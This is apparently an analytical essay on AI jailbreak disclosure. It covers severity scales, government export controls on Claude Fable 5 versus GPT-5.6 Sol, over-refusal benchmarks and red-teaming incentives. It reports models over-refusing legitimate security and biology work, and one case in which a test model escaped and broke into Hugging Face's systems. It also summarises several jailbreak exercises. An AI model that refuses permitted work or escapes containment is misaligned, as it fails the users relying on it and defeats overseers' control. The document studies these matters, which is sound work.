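On this scale, the dispute over Amazon's report depends on capability gain. Anthropic's tests found no gain, which would make the jailbreak CJS-0 whatever its other scores. If the government was right that the jailbreak gave access to something special, those other scores would have been worrying, because the technique needed little skill and the press had printed it by 15 June. The scale would not have settled the dispute by itself, but it would have made clear that both sides needed to test for capability gain, which they could have done in an afternoon.

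Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute, and the scale's most important rule settles that dispute in the company's favour. That doesn't make the rule wrong, because comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to measure how much harm it adds. Amazon, whose report started the dispute, is also helping to develop the scale.

The rule could still give developers poor incentives. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models immediately count as less severe, and each developer can cite the others' models to play down jailbreaks of its own. This is a practical concern because FAR.AI's July test, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found that some leading models were far easier to jailbreak than others. The rule also rewards delay. Moussouris expected foreign and downloadable models to match Fable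 5 within months, so a jailbreak's severity might fall if a company took that long to grade the report.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the natural comparison, because testers found broader jailbreaks in it than in Claude Fable 5, but the government let it go on sale. OpenAI first released it to a small group of approved partners on 26 June, at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). *Policy Pulse* reported that the White House cleared a wider release on 8 July and that the public got the model the next day.

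The UK AI Security Institute had tested the model's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI had made repairs between them. OpenAI disclosed at the launch that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and seemed to leave its abilities intact.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
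|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon researchers | UK AI Security Institute |
| What it unlocked | Finding known and planted flaws, and one exploit demonstration | Long tasks, including exploit development |
| Scope | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Universal within cybersecurity |
| When the finding became an issue | Days after public release | Before public release |
| Repair | Classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Specific jailbreaks mitigated, similar ones expected |
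| US government's response | Export controls | A limited preview, then approval |

If breadth is the only measure, the government acted against the less serious jailbreak. OpenAI also worries less about narrow jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and needing a new jailbreak for each one soon makes the attack impractical. In April, the Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS (2026), and that model stayed on sale.

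There are some reasonable explanations for the difference. The Institute could see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the system that monitored answers, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Real attackers would have none of this, so "within hours" overstates how exposed the model was. OpenAI also had the findings before the public launch and worked to block each reported jailbreak. Officials may also have thought the underlying model was less dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, it failed to produce a complete working attack on well-defended software, though the company still rated its cyber abilities as high.

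OpenAI also accepted a staged release when the government asked for one, while Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 and, according to the administration, refused to withdraw it. Anthropic could fairly feel that it had cooperated, since it had told officials the launch date in advance and heard no objection. But cooperation explains the government's treatment of the two companies at least as well as severity does. With only two companies to compare, and a political quarrel involving just one of them, nobody can tell how much each factor counted.

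### Reporting after the suspension

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced its public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, with the unusually open terms already described. The timing makes it likely that the suspension prompted the programme, which would be its most direct effect on disclosure. A better way to report jailbreaks is evidence against the claim that such episodes only make developers more defensive.

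Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards with officials for testing, and give them earlier access to powerful models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick listed such cooperation among the reasons for lifting the controls and kept the right to reimpose them. Kessler told the congressional hearing that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share models before release, although sharing them was officially voluntary. This resembles Schneier's argument about full disclosure, except that the threat behind the request is a shutdown rather than publication.

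A threat that large could make developers safer or merely more careful about what they admit. Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed the Institute's progress in its launch announcement, and OpenAI published worse findings about GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, so the order did not immediately silence either company. Stamos and Moussouris feared instead that developers would remove abilities that defenders need. The extra false alarms in Fable 5 were a small step in that direction.

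Outside testers may lose access as well. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic kept its later model Mythos 5.1 out of the UK Institute's pre-release testing and limited it to selected American organisations. An order that treated foreign access as an export would give a company some reason to do this, but the link is a guess.

The clearest sign of a chilling effect came from Pliny, who claimed in July to have a universal jailbreak and said they were withholding it for fear of "more model bans". Researchers usually hold back because they worry about lawsuits or losing their own accounts. No safe harbour could relieve Pliny's stated worry, which was that everyone else would lose access to the model after a demonstration.

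Outsiders cannot check a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret, and Pliny's previous claim against an Anthropic model had been disputed. Even if this one was real, the harm from keeping it secret depends on whether Pliny told the developer. Supporters of coordinated disclosure want universal jailbreaks kept off social media until they are fixed, so little is lost if the developer received the details. If it did not, its engineers have no example to train a classifier on, and anyone else who finds the same method can use it. Pliny also seems to have concluded that public demonstrations get models banned, but the June order followed a report that Amazon had never published.

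## Whether publicity steers safety work towards the wrong problems

The usual complaint about jailbreak publicity is that it leads companies to work on whatever looks bad in a screenshot instead of whatever does the most harm. This combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the outputs people publicise are mostly harmless, that companies respond by refusing harmless requests, and that researchers gain more from easy, eye-catching jailbreaks than from important ones.

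### What the screenshots show

In August 2025, a day after OpenAI launched GPT-5, the security startup NeuralTrust announced that it had got the model to describe how to make a Molotov cocktail, a weapon that can kill but that long predates chatbots. NeuralTrust left the instructions out of its report, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5*.

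Academic research has also concentrated on outputs whose danger is open to dispute. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed 104 papers on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Of these, 69 dealt only with outputs that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with outputs that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaked private data or material for phishing attacks, 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues concluded that researchers had put too much effort into disputed outputs. But that category includes both bomb-making instructions and pictures with blood in them, so the survey doesn't show how much of the research concerned trivial harms.

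The misuse that companies have documented looks quite different. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same agent against about 30 organisations by passing the work off as legitimate security testing. The second case involved a jailbreak, but the danger came from a long series of technical tasks, which would be hard to show in one screenshot. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats".

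This comparison probably understates other kinds of harm. An AI company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, and hacking is more likely to be discovered than someone obtaining a recipe, because the hacked organisation may notice and complain.

Some attackers may not need jailbreaks. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research arm, Talos, claims without giving figures that state-sponsored hackers banned by AI companies moved to models they run themselves. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that developers' safeguards fail against anyone who controls an open-weight (downloadable) model. If so, some of the work on hosted models' safeguards is misdirected, whether or not publicity prompted it. Those safeguards still matter for any ability that downloadable models lack.

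The best argument for trivial demonstrations is that they can reveal a general weakness. Feffer and colleagues note that researchers routinely ask models how to build a bomb, even though the information is on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. Developers say their models should refuse, so an answer shows that the safeguard is brittle, even if the answer itself alarms nobody.

The strength of this defence depends on whether the same safeguard also protects more dangerous subjects, and often it does not. Davies's team, for example, found one model much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful subjects. Getting a model to produce a Molotov cocktail recipe is therefore weak evidence that it would help with biological weapons. A demonstrator could strengthen the evidence by trying the same technique on a more dangerous request and asking a trusted third party to confirm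 the result without publishing the answer.

Companies often reply that the information was already public. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about this reply. Any doctor knows how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but doctors rarely commit murder because their long training also teaches a moral code. An AI model can give the same ability to someone without that training. The argument is strongest for expert knowledge and adds little for petrol bombs, which don't take expertise to make.

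### Measuring over-blocking

Researchers measure over-blocking by giving a model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting the refusals. One widely used set of prompts, XSTest, pairs safe questions with unsafe ones of similar structure. Another, OR-Bench, collects harmless requests that resemble dangerous instructions.

Refusing more harmless requests does not reliably make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. These were some of their results on OR-Bench:

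| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata was worse than Qwen on both measures, so a company cannot assume that frustrating its users makes its model safer. But this comparison is between different models. Within a single model, engineers who make a classifier more sensitive will usually block more harmful and harmless requests, which is why Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin. The two AI models that graded the answers agreed much less about harmful answers than about refusals, so the right-hand column is less certain.

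*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports more recent figures from six commercial models, each of which was sent every prompt once in August 2026. The table shows the share of harmless prompts they refused on XSTest, the hard part of OR-Bench and a newer set called FalseReject.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
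| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The Opus 5 figures include requests that its safety classifier stopped. The figures for the other models include only the models' own written refusals, because classifiers rarely intervened on those models.

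These models now make too few mistakes on XSTest for it to distinguish them, but they still make many on the harder sets. The prompts in those sets were chosen because they were likely to cause mistakes, so a score of 24% does not mean that a model refuses a quarter of ordinary requests. According to CSO, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards would intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because most users never ask about malware, a low average can still mean frequent interventions for security professionals.

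Jordan also found that the classifier, not the model, caused about three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. The classifier is the part a developer can retrain quickly after a jailbreak report, so it is the first place to look for any over-blocking that publicity causes.

### Security professionals locked out

People who work in security complained as soon as Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, said that the model refused anything remotely related to security, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security startup, said that asking the model to write secure code was enough to get a user moved to the older Opus 4.8. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told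 CSO that the same thing happened to his routine work investigating break-ins.

Suiche nevertheless defended the caution because he thought it was better to block too much when a model is new and relax the rules later.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give approved security professionals access with fewer refusals, but these did not end the complaints. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, described users whose identical requests got a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even after approval. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that his profession needs the help that filters tend to block because a suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice, and it is hard to confirm the danger without trying to exploit the flaw.

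Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, said the restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. That would be perverse, because defenders would lose time while criminals used the same models. But the move to open models has other causes. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense said his company runs models on its own computers when looking for flaws, mainly to keep the findings secret, because an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Some researchers said the filters caused them little trouble, because they use AI only for preparatory work and find the flaws themselves.

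Cisco Talos describes the most serious example. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, the model refused. The investigators lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Cisco Talos calls such delays a "safety penalty" and points out that few organisations could have switched so easily. It advises security teams to record how often their models refuse requests. Such records would be much better evidence than a collection of complaints.

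### Did publicised attacks make refusals worse?

There is very little evidence that publicised attacks caused the refusals. Neither Jordan nor Al Hasan and Biswas tested a model before and after such an attack, so their figures cannot show the cause.

The dates of the Fable 5 complaints are evidence against publicity as the cause. Anthropic had set its classifiers before Franceschi-Bicchierai's article appeared, a day after the launch, and before Amazon took its report to the government the following day. Anthropic added a classifier that caused more false alarms after the Amazon report, but that report was private.

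Anthropic's broadest restriction also began before the launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately released the model with almost all biology questions blocked because its own tests had indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The paper also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. It gives capability tests and intelligence, rather than screenshots, as the reasons for the restriction, though this is the company's own account of its motives.

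Refusals then became less common. In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier after consulting experts, and measured about 85% fewer interventions in its tests. The classifier now usually allowed questions about lab results and symptoms, but the company still blocked professional work in virology and toxicology. In September some users saw about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the new Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's safeguards still intervened more readily than those of Opus 5.

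Publicity may have helped to reduce over-blocking. One founder told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Companies find it hard to ignore complaints from paying customers. But Anthropic had said in June that it meant to relax its safeguards over time, so it might have made the same changes without the complaints.

Shen and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after test when they tested three 2023 versions of ChatGPT. By November, most of the widely shared jailbreaks had stopped working, but the model still answered the same forbidden questions about as often as before when the researchers asked them plainly. OpenAI had apparently blocked the publicised prompts without making the model more cautious in general. The researchers did not test ordinary harmless requests, so they cannot rule out that the model also began refusing some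 of those.

### Who gains from an easy jailbreak

Like NeuralTrust, the AI security startup SPLX announced a jailbreak the day after GPT-5's launch. It ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and reported that 89% succeeded when the model had no system prompt, the standing instructions that a business normally adds. With a basic system prompt, 43% succeeded, and with a more protective one, 45% did. SPLX called the model without a system prompt "nearly unusable" for businesses.

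Both companies had a commercial reason to hurry, since a frightening story about a new model helps them sell protection. In a single day, a company can also run attacks it already has but has hardly any time to look for a new kind of weakness. NeuralTrust, for instance, relied on a technique it had introduced in June. Launch-day announcements will therefore tend to repeat what people already know about jailbreaks, and the most alarming number may come from a set-up that few customers use.

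Public demonstrations can still correct a company's claims. OpenAI and Microsoft had both praised GPT-5's safety, but SPLX found that the older GPT-4o resisted attacks better in several set-ups. Without a system prompt, 71% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, compared with 89% against GPT-5. SPLX chose the scenarios, so the comparison is not neutral, but a customer deciding whether to upgrade would want to know the result and was unlikely to hear it from OpenAI.

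Academics have different incentives, which one researcher, Rando, thinks have gone wrong. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando complained that jailbreaks were turning into a new ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which research groups competed for small improvements in a score. The first jailbreak papers showed that a model's refusals were easy to get around, and a few later ones found new kinds of attack. Many of the rest, Rando wrote, take a known weakness and raise the success rate by a few percentage points. Researchers testing a model's defences still tend to use one of the original attacks rather than its slightly better successors, which suggests that the successors added little.

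Rando compares this with the history of buffer overruns, the memory fault behind the Code Red worm. After the first well-known paper on exploiting them, the papers that mattered introduced a fundamentally different attack or a defence, and security researchers did not publish hundreds of near-copies. Rando wants jailbreak researchers to do the same, by attacking systems that developers claim are robust or by studying new kinds of product, such as AI agents.

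On the website ICLR Blogposts, Rando also answers colleagues' objections. Some said that routine papers train newcomers, who may later make a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but would rather see newcomers learn on more promising problems. Others said that models are becoming more robust. Rando accepts this but attributes most of the progress to closed systems with many hidden parts. These systems protect users but make it harder for scientists to tell whether the underlying problem is closer to a solution. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field made slow progress even on simple problems with image classifiers, and that the problems with language models are less clearly defined.

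Following Rando's advice would make it harder to find out whether jailbreaks get fixed. He sees little value in a paper showing that a small change defeats a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. But a company's customers don't know whether a particular patch has failed, and the only way to find out is to try such small changes. In its audit, FAR.AI recombined known attacks and found hundreds of working jailbreaks in Grok 4.5. Somebody has to do this kind of work, even if it yields no new science and may not deserve a place at a scientific conference.

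Feffer and colleagues worry instead that red teaming can become "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies. Testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, and may not have tested harder ones. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two exercises involving other testers lasted six or seven months. None of the six exercises led a company to cancel a release.

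These exercises suggest that publicity isn't the main reason testers choose easy targets. Paid workers with a time limit and no audience behaved much like launch-day demonstrators, because both gain from quick results. Keeping jailbreaks quiet would not change that incentive, but giving testers more time or paying them more for difficult findings might.

In every case Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but they object to treating it as an answer to every safety question. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's own red team also acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well such testing works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Jailbreak screenshots encourage this focus because they show only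 what one model wrote, not the system or the people around it.

### What budgets would reveal

Even a badly chosen demonstration might be useful if managers fund work only on failures that the public can see. Something like this happened with cars, when the US regulator asked for a recall on the day the Jeep story appeared. There is less evidence of it in AI. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. No public failure of Fable 5 can have prompted that, although years of embarrassing jailbreaks of earlier models may have made the decision easier.

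This is one of the few public facts about how an AI company allocates its safety staff, but it is of limited use because Anthropic did not give the number of people before or after the change, or say what work the transferred staff had left. If they came from a team studying a more serious danger, the doubling would itself have steered safety work towards the wrong problem. Feffer and colleagues found the same gap in 2024, as none of their six cases included the full cost of testing.

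A company could settle much of the question from its own records. For each jailbreak report, it would need the severity, the date of any publicity and the hours engineers spent on it. If engineers spent ten days on a report that was in the newspapers and two days on an equally severe one that wasn't, the difference might be a coincidence, but a hundred such pairs would be strong evidence that publicity determined priorities. Someone other than the engineers who did the repairs should grade the severity, ideally without knowing which reports had become public. The company could also compare its plans from before and after a demonstration to see which projects it had postponed, since repair logs wouldn't include them.

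Outsiders can't see any of this, but they could measure over-blocking themselves. A research group could send the 1,319 prompts in OR-Bench-Hard to the same model every day and check whether refusals jump after each publicised jailbreak. With that many prompts, a rise in the refusal rate from 24% to 30% would be easy to distinguish from chance. The group would have to keep a second set of prompts private, in case the developer trained its classifier on the public ones. It would also need the developer's promise not to close its account, since sending more than a thousand suspicious-looking requests a day is likely to attract attention.
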